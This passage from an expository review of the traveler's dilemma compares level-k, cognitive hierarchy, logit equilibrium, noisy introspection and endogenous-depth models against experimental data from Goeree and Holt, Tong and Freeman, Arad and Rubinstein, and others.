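But the top claim is also common when it costs more. In *Interaction of Reasoning Ability and Distributional Preferences in a Social Dilemma* (Baader and Vostroknutov, 2017), 118 students at Maastricht University played once, with claims from 10 to 100 tokens and a bonus of 10. Each token was worth 10 euro cents, so a player could earn up to €10.90. The students played two other games afterwards and learned the result only at the end of the session. Of the 54 economics and business students, 30% claimed 100, compared with more than half of the 64 students from other subjects.

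In the two groups combined, at least two in five students claimed 100. Against such opponents, claiming 100 instead of 99 costs at least 36 cents on average, over ten times the loss in Goeree and Holt's game. That is still a modest sum, but it is harder to dismiss as too small to notice. The economics students, who claimed 100 less often, also did better in a separate game that tests whether people can reason backwards from the end. This fits the idea that some people claim 100 because they have not thought of undercutting it. But the two groups also differed in how they preferred to divide money among other people, so reasoning ability may not fully explain the difference in their claims.

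The published results group claims into bands, so they give only an upper limit on how many people claimed exactly one less than the top. With claims from 180 to 300 and a bonus of 5, at most 24% of the paid players, 17% of the lecture audiences and 16% of the course students claimed 299. In each group, at least twice as many people claimed 300 as 299. Among the experts, however, 99 could have been more or less common than the top claim of 100, since ten of them claimed 100 and 23 claimed something from 95 to 99.

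## Level-1 play and its dependence on the assumed naive player

Of the claims 299 and 300, only 299 can be a best reply to a belief about the other player. Level-k reasoning, a leading model of limited strategic thinking, can explain claims of 299. It assumes that people start with a simple guess about what an unthinking opponent would do and take a few steps of reasoning from there. In the traveler's dilemma, the predicted claim depends heavily on that guess. In Basu's version of the game, three guesses that economists have considered lead a player who takes one step to claims of 99, of 50, and of 96 or 97.

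### Level-k reasoning and its origin

The model starts from a level-0 player, who chooses without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player believes the other is level 0 and makes the best reply to that player. A level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and in general a level-k player makes the best reply to level k − 1. Every player from level 1 up maximizes her expected payoff given her belief about the other player, but that belief may be wrong.

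Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) point out in their survey of this research, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that level-0 players may exist only in the minds of level-1 players. The survey also explains that a level-k player never works through the deletion argument, but in a two-player game her choice survives the first k deletions. If Lucy starts from an expected claim of 100, she needs 98 steps to get down to 2. Most people in the experiments surveyed took between one and three steps.

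The model dates from the mid-1990s. Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, had people play a series of symmetric games with three choices each, without telling them any results between games. By Crawford and colleagues' account, 35 of the 40 players fitted one type with a probability of at least 90%. Of these, 18 were level 2, 8 were level 1 and 9 played the Nash equilibrium with some errors. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, ran a similar experiment but allowed for more types, and found 9 level-1 players and only one level-2 player. Another 17 fitted a new "worldly" type, which replies to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Crawford and colleagues suspect that this type fits the data too closely, since its beliefs depend on numbers that Stahl and Wilson estimated from the same data. The count at each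 level depends on which other types a researcher allows for.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) studied a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to match a given fraction of the average choice. Nagel took 50 as the starting point. If the fraction is two-thirds, one step from 50 gives about 33 and two steps give about 22; if it is one-half, they give 25 and 12.5. In both versions, almost half of the first-round guesses were close to one of the first two steps, and no more than a tenth were at the third step or beyond.

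Nagel suggested that the starting point could be either the average guess of someone who picks at random or a number that stands out. Her results cannot distinguish the two, because a player who expects an average of 50 makes the same guess either way. Tong (2020), in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics*, makes this point about guessing games in general, in a chapter written with David Freeman. Most plausible assumptions about level 0 lead to the same best reply in those games, but to different ones in the traveler's dilemma.

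Nagel also tested 100 as the starting point for players' reasoning and rejected it for most of them. Her result is weak evidence against a starting point of $100 in the traveler's dilemma, because 100 is only the highest number allowed in her game, while Lucy and Pete would each receive $100 if both claimed it.

### Telling a level-1 player from others who claim high numbers

If Lucy claims 99 because she expects Pete to claim 100, she is a level-1 player. A level-0 player might claim 100 because it is the largest amount allowed, without considering what Pete will do. Their claims differ by only one, but they are at different levels because only Lucy based her claim on a prediction of Pete's.

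A cooperator may also claim 100 after careful thought. If she expects Pete to claim 100, she can understand that claiming 99 would gain her $1 and cost him $3, and still not want to do it. A level-1 player with the same forecast would claim 99 for the extra dollar. Crawford and colleagues describe a related idea, team reasoning, in which each player follows the rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. In the traveler's dilemma, that rule is to claim 100.

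A sophisticated player correctly predicts how people really play and makes the best reply. Against the game theorists who played Basu's version, she would have claimed 97. A level-3 player who starts from 100 would also claim 97, and it is one of the two best claims for a level-1 player who expects a random number. So a single claim of 97 does not show which kind of player made it. Sophisticated players may be rare, though. In their second experiment, Stahl and Wilson looked for people who predicted others' choices correctly and found none.

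*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, an experimental study of the two-thirds guessing game, changed what players believed about their opponents and found that players' apparent level depended on how sophisticated they thought their opponents were. Someone who plays like a level-1 player may therefore be able to reason further but doubt that others will. Crawford and colleagues think such doubt is the main reason people stop at low levels, although they call the evidence inconclusive.

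### The level-1 claim under three anchors

Level-k reasoning starts from an anchor, the assumed behaviour of a level-0 player. Most applications assume that this player picks every option with equal probability, partly for convenience. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, call this a placeholder assumption that later research could relax. They add that it avoids giving any choice a probability of zero, which would make the model fail completely as soon as one person made that choice.

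Tong compares this uniform anchor with a top anchor, where a level-0 player claims M, and a middle anchor, where she claims the midpoint of the range.

The top and middle anchors are easy to work out, because they make a level-1 player certain of a single number. Her best reply is then one less than that number for any R above 1. The top anchor gives M − 1, which is 99 in Basu's game, and the middle anchor gives 50, one below the midpoint of 51. The size of the bonus has no effect on either. Heller and Winter's remark that two claims of 99 are consistent with level-1 behaviour therefore relies on the top anchor. (If a level-0 player claimed m, every higher level would claim m too, and Tong notes that this is the same prediction as Nash equilibrium.)

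With the uniform anchor, a level-1 player thinks that every claim from m to M is equally likely. Suppose Lucy considers raising her claim from x to x + 1. The effect depends on what Pete claims:

- If he claims more than x + 1, she still has the lower claim and gets $1 more. There are M − x − 1 such claims.
- If he claims x + 1, she used to undercut him and now matches him, so she loses R − 1.
- If he claims x, she used to match him and now exceeds him, so she loses R.
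- If he claims less than x, her payment stays the same.

These add up to M − x − 2R. Dividing this sum by the number of possible claims, M − m + 1, gives the change in her average payment. She gains by raising her claim as long as x is below M − 2R. At M − 2R the change is zero, so M − 2R and M − 2R + 1 are equally good claims, and any further increase loses money. If both are below m, every increase loses money and she claims m.

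In Basu's game, for example, raising a claim from 50 to 51 gains $1 against each of the 49 claims from 52 to 100. It loses $1 if Pete claims 51 and $2 if he claims 50. The net gain is $46 across Pete's 99 possible claims, or about 46 cents on average. This average gain shrinks by about a cent with each step and reaches zero at a claim of 96.

| Range of claims | Bonus R | Top anchor | Middle anchor | Uniform anchor |
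|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 100 | 2 | 99 | 50 | 96 or 97 |
| 10 to 100 | 10 | 99 | 54 | 80 or 81 |
| 80 to 200 | 5 | 199 | 139 | 190 or 191 |
| 80 to 200 | 80 | 199 | 139 | 80 |
| 180 to 300 | 5 | 299 | 239 | 290 or 291 |
| 180 to 300 | 180 | 299 | 239 | 180 |

Of the three anchors, only the uniform one reproduces the effect of the bonus. When R is 5, a level-1 player claims 290 or 291, and when R is 180 she claims 180, as nearly 80% of Goeree and Holt's players did. With the top anchor she would claim 299 in both cases. The Nash equilibrium claim is also 180, but a player with the uniform anchor reaches it in one step of reasoning and needs no beliefs about Pete's rationality. She expects an average of about 359 cents from claiming 180 and about 61 from claiming 300.

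This success does not show that people reason from a uniform anchor, and Tong and Freeman (2021) found that few players of the traveler's dilemma do. The anchor also yields precise predictions, but players lose little by deviating from them. In Basu's game, a level-1 player who expects every claim to be equally likely averages $49.08 by claiming 96 or 97. She would average only 3 cents less by claiming 99 and 6 cents less by claiming 100. With the top anchor, claiming 100 earns her a dollar less than the best reply.

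The tie between two level-1 claims complicates the higher levels because a level-2 player's best reply depends on which claim she expects. She is not generally indifferent between two neighbouring claims, although Tong describes her that way too. If Lucy is sure that Pete will claim 96, her best reply is 95, and if she is sure he will claim 97, it is 96. If she thinks the two are equally likely, 95 and 96 pay the same on average because R is 2. With a larger bonus, 95 would pay more.

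A level-1 player's anchor could also mix two of these. In the game with claims from 180 to 300, suppose Lucy thinks Pete may claim 300 and will otherwise pick at random. If she gives 300 a probability between about 7% and 66%, her best reply is 299 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180. So the top anchor fails to reproduce the effect of the bonus because it makes her certain that Pete will claim 300. She can think that claim fairly likely and still respond to the bonus as Goeree and Holt's players did.

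Some independent evidence supports a mixture. Tong reports that Wright and Leyton-Brown used data from many other games to find the level-0 rule that predicts best. In the traveler's dilemma, their rule puts about 80% of its weight on uniform choice. If the remaining 20% fell on the top claim, a level-1 player would switch between 299 and 180 in this way.

### Cognitive hierarchy

In plain level-k reasoning, a level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is an odd thing to be sure of. Camerer and colleagues proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player believes that others are a mixture of all the lower levels. She knows the true relative proportions of those levels but thinks that nobody else reasons as far as she does. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption by citing overconfidence and the limits of working memory.

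Camerer and colleagues also assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average level τ. The share of players at level k is e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>k</sup>/k!, so each level's share is τ/k times the share of the level below, and high levels are rare. They found that averages between 1 and 2 explain the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 for predicting new ones. The table below shows the shares for τ = 1.5, as given by Berger, De Silva and Fellner-Röhling (2016) in *Cognitive Hierarchies in the Minimizer Game*.

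Level 1 is the same in both models, because only level 0 is below it. A worked example, calculated from the definitions rather than fitted to data, shows the difference at higher levels. In Basu's game with R = 2, the top anchor and an average level of 1.5, level-0 players claim 100 and level-1 players claim 99. A level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are level 1, which are the two groups' relative shares. She claims 98, which earns her $100 for certain. Claiming 99 would earn her $101 against level-0 players and $99 against level-1 players, an average of $99.80.

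A level-3 player believes that 28% of the others will claim 100, 41% will claim 99 and 31% will claim 98. Claiming 97 would pay her $99 for certain. Claiming 98 would pay $100 against the first two groups and $98 against the third, an average of $99.38, so she claims 98 too. Moving from 98 to 97 gains a dollar against everyone who claims 98 and loses a dollar against everyone who claims more, so it is worthwhile only if more than half of the others claim 98. A level-4 player puts that share at 40%. This estimate keeps rising with the level but never exceeds 44%, so every level from 2 up claims 98.

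| Level | Share of players | Claim in plain level-k | Claim in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 98 | 98 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 97 | 98 |
| 4 and above | 6.6% | 96 or lower | 98 |

In plain level-k, each further step lowers the claim by one, and a player who takes enough steps claims 2. In the cognitive hierarchy, further steps eventually stop lowering the claim, because a player who can reason ten steps ahead still believes that most people do not reason that far. The lowest claim depends on the average level. Camerer and colleagues estimated an average of 3.7 for game theorists in a guessing game, and with that average the lowest claim in the example would be 96.

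A larger bonus R also lowers the stopping point slightly, because going one lower is worthwhile once more than 1/R of the other players are at the current lowest claim. With claims from 180 to 300 and an average level of 1.5, the lowest claim is 297 when R is 5 and 294 when R is 180. This difference is too small for mixing the levels to fix the problem with the top anchor.

The uniform anchor does better with the large bonus. Level-1 players claim 180, and Camerer and colleagues proved that once one level plays a pure equilibrium strategy, all higher levels play it too. About 78% of players would then claim 180, very close to what Goeree and Holt found. The remaining players would be level-0 and claim 240 on average, but the actual remainder averaged about 280. The uniform anchor does badly with the small bonus. It predicts that fewer than one player in 500 would claim exactly 300, but half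 did, according to Rubinstein's breakdown of Goeree and Holt's data. The share of about 80% that Goeree and Holt reported includes claims slightly below 300.

Evidence from other games does not settle whether plain level-k or the cognitive hierarchy model is better. Crawford and colleagues wrote that no study had clearly separated the two models' predictions about choices, although records of which payoffs people looked up favoured plain level-k. Berger and colleagues later designed a game to separate them. Many players each pick one of a few amounts of money, and one of those who picked the least popular amount wins it. The choices were close to the cognitive hierarchy model's prediction with an average level of 1.5, and no mixture of plain level-k types fitted them. But Berger and colleagues used many players to keep concern for others from affecting choices, and such concern might affect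 choices in the traveler's dilemma.

Neither model explains why anyone claims the top number. Berger and colleagues note that the cognitive hierarchy cannot explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone above level 0 makes a best reply and so never chooses a dominated strategy. For the same reason, only level-0 players can claim 100 in Basu's game or 300 in Rubinstein's.

In Rubinstein's lecture audiences, 55% of people claimed 300. If these were the level-0 players and levels follow a Poisson distribution, the average level would be about 0.6 and 33% of people would be level 1. Level-1 players would all claim 299, but at most 17% of the audiences did. Plain level-k avoids this problem because it lets the share at each level take any value. It still requires more than half of the audiences to be level 0, a group that Crawford and colleagues report is usually small or absent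 in other games.

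## Tests of whether players reason from an anchor

Different kinds of reasoning can lead to the same claim, so researchers learn more by having the same person play several versions of the game. If a player counts down from the upper limit, their claim should change when the limit changes. If they expect the other player to claim at random, their claim should also change with the bonus.

### Thirty versions of the game for each player

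Tong and Freeman (2021), in *Anchors of strategic reasoning in the traveler's dilemma*, used this method, and Tong's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Sixty people at Simon Fraser University each played 30 rounds with an anonymous partner, without learning anything about the partner's claims as they played. Their earnings came from one randomly drawn round, at ten Canadian cents a point. Players faced ten ranges of allowed claims, all between 20 and 200, three times each, first with a bonus of 5, then with a bonus of 20, and then with 5 again.

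Widening the range from 20–120 to 20–160 distinguishes the top anchor from the middle anchor. It raises a claim that follows the top by 40 and one that follows the middle by 20, while the equilibrium claim stays at 20. Raising the bonus from 5 to 20 lowers a level-1 claim by 30 under the uniform anchor but does not change it under the top or middle anchor.

Almost half of the 1,800 claims fell on exactly three points: the top of the range (21%), the bottom (19%) and the midpoint (6%). Players who undercut the top or the midpoint would claim one point less, so those who claimed exactly either point were apparently naming the anchor itself. At least three people claimed the top in all 30 rounds, including the ten with the larger bonus, and at least one person always claimed the bottom.

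Tong and Freeman fitted fifteen models to each person's claims. Twelve of these are strategic:

- two versions of Nash equilibrium and six of level-k, which combine the different anchors with two kinds of error;
- three versions of noisy introspection, a relative of level-k in which players at each level make errors and expect errors from the level below;
- logit equilibrium, in which players choose better replies more often than worse ones and correctly predict each other's errors.

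The other three models describe people who usually claim the maximum, usually claim the midpoint, or pick at random. Tong and Freeman counted someone as reasoning from an anchor only if a strategic model fit significantly better than the matching non-strategic one.

| Model that describes the person best | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (claims the bottom) | 16 |
| One or more steps from the top | 11 |
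| One or more steps from the middle | 8 |
| One or more steps from a uniform anchor | 1 |
| Logit equilibrium | 1 |
| Claims the top itself | 14 |
| Claims the midpoint itself | 8 |
| Claims at random | 1 |

Tong summarises this as 27% Nash, 33% boundedly strategic and 40% non-strategic players. The 40% corresponds to 24 people, but the table's non-strategic rows contain only 23, so the figure seems to include the person in the logit equilibrium row.

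Many high claims therefore look like level-0 claims. Of the 25 people whose claims followed the highest allowed claim, 14 usually named it and 11 undercut it. This fits Rubinstein's view that 300 is an instinctive response, although the non-strategic group would also include a cooperator who chose the highest claim after careful thought. Tong also cites a 2015 study by Marina Agranov and co-authors that put 45% of players of the two-thirds guessing game at level 0, far more than earlier studies had found.

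The division between level 0 and level 1 is less sharp than it appears in the table. One person claimed the exact top in about 20 of the 30 rounds. A level-k model with the top anchor fitted this person much better than the model of someone who always intends to claim the top. The estimated average was 0.45 steps of reasoning, below Tong and Freeman's cutoff of 0.5, so this person counts as non-strategic despite apparently undercutting in some rounds.

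### The bonus, the uniform anchor and the bottom of the range

Only one of the 20 boundedly strategic players reasoned from a uniform anchor, although this anchor best predicts how claims respond to the bonus. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as a quarter, but it is unlikely to be the majority needed to justify the usual assumption that everyone reasons from a uniform anchor.

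Yet the players did respond to the bonus. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, the average claim was 0.60 in the first ten rounds, 0.48 when the bonus rose to 20, and 0.62 when it went back to 5. If everyone had been a level-1 player with a uniform anchor, the average would have started higher, at about 0.92, and dropped about twice as far, to 0.68.

Errors could account for some of this response. A player who is sure that the other will claim the top gives up 4 points by matching it when the bonus is 5, but 19 points when the bonus is 20. If people make mistakes less often when they lose more points by them, fewer will claim the top when the bonus is large. Some players may also have mixed the top and uniform anchors. None of the fifteen models includes such a mixture, so the experiment counts against a purely uniform anchor but not against a mixed one.

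The 16 people in the Nash group may not have reasoned their way to the equilibrium. Tong acknowledges that someone with a habit of naming the lowest number would make the same claims. The non-strategic models include habits of claiming the highest number and the midpoint but not the lowest, so anyone who habitually claims the lowest counts as a Nash player. Adding a model of that habit would not separate the two kinds of player, because both models predict the same claim in every round, whatever the limits are.

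Varying the bonus also fails to separate error-prone equilibrium players from cautious players who have never thought about equilibrium and only want to avoid the penalty. Both should stray from the lowest claim less often when doing so loses them 20 points rather than 5. The 27% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of players who followed the deletion argument to its end and acted on it.

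### The reasons players give

In *Travelers' types*, Brañas-Garza, Espinosa and Rey-Biel (2011) asked players to explain their claims. They analysed answers from 238 first-year economics students at the University of Granada who had not yet had lectures on game theory. Claims ran from 20 to 120, with a bonus of 20 for 184 students and 5 for the other 54. The instructions described two firms setting prices, and the students earned points towards their course grade. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study coded the students' written comments.

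As in Tong and Freeman's experiment, the claims clustered at the bottom, around the middle and at the top. About 30% of the students claimed 20, but no comment justified a claim with explicit equilibrium reasoning, with or without the word "equilibrium". The most common concern, raised in a third of the comments, was earning nothing. With a bonus of 20, a player who claims more than 20 earns nothing if the other player claims 20. Most claims of 20 in this group probably came from caution or a wish to beat the other player, and the same may be true of many players in Tong and Freeman's Nash group.

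Brañas-Garza and colleagues then used principal components analysis, which combines variables that tend to occur together. The six resulting components accounted for 48.5% of the variation in the coded comments. The researchers could assign 144 of the students to one main component.

| Main component in the student's comments | Number of students | Average claim |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting a rival who is likely to claim more | 42 | 83 |
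| The middle of the range | 34 | 67 |
| Avoiding risk and losses | 30 | 28 |
| Avoiding the penalty | 26 | 40 |
| Beating the rival | 9 | 37 |
| Aiming for a high payoff | 3 | 100 |

Brañas-Garza and colleagues liken the reasoning in the undercutting group to that of level-1 players, but the group's component also covers comments about probabilities and about expecting the rival to claim a high number. The group has 42 members, but the coders found a stated intention to undercut in only 10.5% of all comments, or about 25 students. The group's average claim is far below the 119 that the top anchor predicts and close to the 80 or 81 that the uniform anchor predicts with a bonus of 20. The match with the uniform anchor is weak evidence because the claims vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 30.

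The comments also cast doubt on anchors that consist of a single number. More than a quarter of the students mentioned probabilities when writing about the rival's choice, while the coders recorded a definite forecast of one number for only one student. Tong cites similar results from a 2019 experiment in which Daniel Fragiadakis and co-authors asked players of an undercutting game what they believed about their opponents. Most players thought several types of opponent were possible, which fits the cognitive hierarchy better than plain level-k.

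People can invent reasons after they choose, so the comments need independent support, and results from other tasks provide a little. Students whose comments fitted the undercutting component tended to score higher on a mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.21. Those who wrote about avoiding risk were also more cautious in two other tasks involving uncertainty. Students' claims did not significantly predict the test score or behaviour in the other tasks, so the comments seem to contain information about the students that the claims do not.

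This evidence has two weaknesses. The coders agreed on 92% of their entries, but most entries recorded only that a reason was absent, and two people coding at random at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. The grade points also depended on each student's rank among their classmates, which gave students a reason to beat each other. This may be why 12% of them mentioned earning more than the rival, and fewer than 4% mentioned equity.

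### A game with an obvious starting point

In the traveler's dilemma, a researcher has to guess the anchor and then infer how many steps a player reasoned from it. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game that removes most of this guesswork in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an additional 20 shekels.

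The natural starting point is 20, the largest amount a player can get for certain. Against a request of 20, asking for 19 pays 39 shekels. A request of 19 is also the best reply to an opponent who picks at random, because it gives up one certain shekel for a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus. The top and uniform anchors therefore lead to the same level-1 choice, unlike in the traveler's dilemma. Level-2 players ask for 18 and level-3 players ask for 17.

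Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play this game once. Other students played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays 17 shekels before any bonus, so asking for less than 19 costs nothing extra.

| Request | Equilibrium, basic version | Basic version (108 students) | Cycle version (72) | Costless version (53) |
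|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 (level 1) | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 (level 2) | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 (level 3) | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 50% | 20% | 7% | 16% |

In the basic version, 74% of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, which are one to three steps below 20. When Arad and Rubinstein unexpectedly asked for an explanation afterwards, almost all of those who chose 18 or 19, and 77% of those who chose 17, described this kind of step-by-step reasoning. Only one student described four steps. Those who chose numbers below 17 often said they had guessed.

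The number of steps these students took depended on the version of the game they played. Arad and Rubinstein assigned most of them to the three versions at random, and level-1 choices were three to four times as common in the variants as in the basic version. Both variants draw attention to 20, and Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the students therefore expected more people to choose it and stopped one step below. An estimate of how deeply people reason in one game may not hold even for a slightly different game.

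The results show that most students of this kind can undercut an obvious number and do so when the game encourages it. Only 6% of them named the top number, compared with about half of the players in Rubinstein's version of the traveler's dilemma. An inability to take one step of reasoning therefore probably does not explain most claims of 300.

Results from the 11–20 game cannot show which explanation is right, because the game differs from the traveler's dilemma in several ways at once. Undercutting a request of 20 almost doubles a player's payment, from 20 to 39 shekels, while undercutting a claim of 300 raises it only from $300 to $304. The rules of the 11–20 game also point directly to the best reply. Arad and Rubinstein also note that undercutting in their game does not reduce the other player's payment. In the traveler's dilemma it does, and somebody might claim 300 to avoid reducing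 the other player's payment.

Arad and Rubinstein also explain why steps are harder to count in the traveler's dilemma. Suppose Lucy thinks there is a 70% chance that Pete will claim 300 and a 30% chance that he will claim 299. With a bonus of $5, claiming 299 would earn her $302.50 on average, and claiming 298 would earn her $303 for certain. She therefore claims 298, which looks like two steps down from 300, even though she thinks Pete will probably claim 300 itself. If she held the same beliefs about requests of 20 and 19 in the 11–20 game, she would request 19. She would do better by requesting 18 only if she thought the chance of Pete requesting 19 was above 52.5%.

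### Whether level-1 choices come from level-1 thinking

A model can predict choices well while misdescribing the reasoning behind them. In their survey, Vincent Crawford and colleagues report that level-k models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. But Arad and Rubinstein describe a case where a good fit was probably misleading. When Crawford and Nagore Iriberri fitted a level-k model to a game of hide-and-seek, the best fit included many players at levels 3 and 4. Stefan Penczynski later analysed the arguments that players of the same game gave for their choices, and found that they had no common starting point and that only a few took more than two steps.

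In *Who is Strategic?*, Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016) developed a test that does not rely on players' explanations. Stanford students played 20 two-person guessing games, in which each player tries to guess a given multiple of the other's guess. Of 150 students, 45 matched one of the standard models in at least eight games, including 14 who matched level 1. The students then faced an unexpected second task. Some had to repeat their own earlier guesses. Others played against a computer that made their own earlier guesses, which they could not see.

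A player who follows a rule of thumb, such as always choosing a number near the middle, should be able to apply it again, but she may not realise that she can use it to predict the computer's guess and reply to that guess. A player who originally thought about her opponent should manage both tasks.

Among the 63 students who had to repeat their guesses, 13 of the 18 who matched a standard model succeeded in at least eight games, compared with 18 of the other 45. Fragiadakis and colleagues also found that students who matched a model were as good at replying to their own earlier guesses as at repeating them, while the rest were much worse at replying than at repeating. Students who could see the number they were replying to found the best reply in 595 of 600 cases, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.

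This is evidence against the view that level-k choices are usually accidents or rules of thumb, at least in guessing games. The evidence is weaker for level 1, since only five of the students who had to repeat their guesses matched that level, and three of them succeeded. The result also applies to people who matched a model repeatedly, whereas a single claim of 299 in the traveler's dilemma could much more easily come from accident or a habit of choosing something just below the limit. The 11 people in Tong and Freeman's study who reasoned from the top met a stricter standard, because their claims followed the upper limit over many rounds, but that habit could still explain some of their claims.

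Doubt about others may also explain why people who reason from an anchor take so few steps. Arad and Rubinstein think their students stopped at three steps because they did not expect others to take more than two. They suggest that this may come from a limit on human reasoning, since most people struggle to follow a sentence about what A thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) tested directly whether this kind of limit explains why players depart from common belief in rationality, and found that it did not for at least 60% of participants.

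## Explanations that compete with level-1 reasoning

A level-1 player makes no mistakes, takes one step of reasoning whatever the stakes, replies to a definite belief about the other player and cares only about her own money. Economists have proposed rival explanations that drop one or another of these assumptions. Each has to explain why, when the game is played once, people claim little if the bonus is large and a lot if it is small, with many of the small-bonus claims at the very top of the range. Goeree and Holt's experiment is a convenient test because the same 50 people chose claims between 180 and 300 cents both with a bonus of 5 cents and with a bonus of 180.

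### Errors and their price

Suppose Pete claims b. If Lucy claims b − 1, she gets b − 1 + R, and if she claims b + 1, she gets b − R. Claiming just above him instead of just below costs her 2R − 1, which is 9 cents when the bonus R is 5 and 359 cents when it is 180. People who take more care when mistakes cost more will therefore play the two versions differently.

Logit equilibrium makes this idea exact. A player chooses each claim x with a probability proportional to e<sup>π(x)/μ</sup>, where π(x) is the average payment from x and μ measures the size of her errors. If μ is 10 cents, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a claim that pays 10 cents more. When μ is close to zero she almost always makes the best reply, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random. It is an equilibrium because both players correctly predict each other's choice probabilities, including the errors.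 Errors can then reinforce each other, because if Pete sometimes claims a high number by mistake, high claims become more profitable for Lucy.

This explanation can come close to the observed claims. If errors are 10 cents and the bonus is 5 cents, the definition implies an average claim of 281 cents in Goeree and Holt's game, without any fitting to data. The actual average was 280 cents. With the same errors and a bonus of 180 cents, practically everyone would claim 180 cents, and nearly 80% of the players did.

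With the small bonus, the example matches the average claim but is far from matching the individual claims. The most common claim would be 290, and only about 3% of players would make it. About 83% would claim 294 or less, compared with 26% in the experiment, and fewer than 3% would claim 300, compared with half in the experiment.

No other value of μ solves the problem at the top of the range. In a logit equilibrium every claim has some chance of occurring, so 299, which weakly dominates 300, has a higher expected payoff, and players must choose it more often than 300. A smooth error model also gives nearly equal probabilities to claims with nearly equal expected payoffs, so it cannot produce a tall spike at one number with few claims beside it. This may be why logit equilibrium best described only one of Tong and Freeman's 60 players.

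People who play once also have no obvious way to know how often others make mistakes. Goeree and Holt dropped this requirement in *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004), which they designed for games that people play only once. In noisy introspection, Lucy makes an imperfect reply to what she expects of Pete. Her expectation is itself an imperfect reply to what she thinks he expects of her, and so on, with more noise at each layer until the most distant beliefs are close to random. What she expects need not match what Pete does. If her picture of Pete's reasoning is so noisy that she expects him to choose at random, she is a level-1 player with a uniform anchor who makes some errors.

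The best evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from the 11–20 game. In *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) fitted four models of strategic thinking to one version of the game and used them to predict choices and beliefs in five similar versions. The models that predicted best, including noisy introspection, assume that players expect each other to make errors.

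That success does not carry over to the top claim in the traveler's dilemma. Noise in Lucy's reply cannot make her more likely to claim 300 than 299, whatever she believes about Pete. The 11–20 game hardly tests this, since only 6% of Arad and Rubinstein's students named the top number in its basic version.

### The cost of thinking

Level-k models usually treat the number of steps of reasoning as a fixed trait of the player. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) lets it depend on the stakes. Each step k has a value, v(k), which depends only on the payoffs of the game, and a cost, c(k), which depends on the player's ability. The player stops before the first step whose cost exceeds its value. Alaoui and Penta assume only that people behave as if they made this comparison, not that they make it consciously.

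They measure the value of a step by the most a player could gain from changing her present claim, over everything the other player might do. Suppose the bonus is 5 and Lucy's reasoning starts at 300. If Pete claims 300, switching to 299 gains her 4 cents. If he claims 299, her 300 pays 294 and a claim of 298 would pay 303, a gain of 9. No claim of Pete's offers her more, so the first step is worth 9 cents. With a bonus of 180 it is worth 359. These are again the 2R − 1 of the error models. (Alaoui and Penta give 8 and 358, one cent less than the payoff rule implies, which does not affect their argument.)

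Suppose that the fifth step costs Lucy slightly more than 9 cents and that no step costs as much as 180 cents. With the small bonus, she takes at most four steps and claims 296 or more. With the large bonus, she continues down to a claim of 180. The same schedule of costs therefore fits both treatments, even though her reasoning starts from the top anchor. If she always took exactly one step from that anchor, she would claim 299 in both.

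The model can also explain why players claim 300. If the first step costs a player more than 9 cents, she stays at 300 when the bonus is 5, but she may well take the step when the bonus is large and the step is worth 359. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, half of the players claimed 300 with the small bonus and nearly 80% claimed 180 with the large one, so at least a quarter must have done both. A fixed number of steps cannot describe those people if they started from 300 each time. Rubinstein's response times also fit the model, because people who claimed 300 answered faster than people who claimed a little less.

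Alaoui and Penta tested the general idea with a modified 11–20 game. Players who tied received 10 extra tokens, and the reward for asking for exactly one less than the other player was either 20 or 80 tokens. They divided participants into two groups, either by field of study or by test score. When participants faced their own group, the larger reward lowered the average request from 17.3 to 16.8 among the science students and high scorers, and from 16.9 to 15.6 among the humanities students and low scorers. The science students and high scorers also asked for slightly more, 17.7 on average, when they faced the other group, as if they expected those opponents to take fewer steps of reasoning. This last difference was only weakly significant.

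But lower requests need not mean deeper thinking. Suppose a player thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will ask for 20 and a 60% chance that he will ask for 19. With a reward of 20 tokens, asking for 19 earns her 33 on average and asking for 18 earns 30. With a reward of 80, asking for 19 earns 57 and asking for 18 earns 66. She moves from 19 to 18 because the payoffs have changed, not because she has thought further.

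The explanation of Goeree and Holt's traveler's dilemma results also requires a far bigger change in depth of reasoning than this experiment produced. Quadrupling the reward moved the average request by about one step, whereas the explanation has the same player take at most four steps in one version of the game and 120 in the other. If each step from the fifth onwards cost her more than 9 cents, those 116 steps would cost over $10.44 in total, more than twice the $4.79 that anyone could earn. The total would be much lower if she saw the pattern after a few steps and jumped to the lowest claim, because the later steps would take almost no effort. But the explanation would then depend on her noticing a pattern, and a cautious player who simply feared the penalty would make the same claim.

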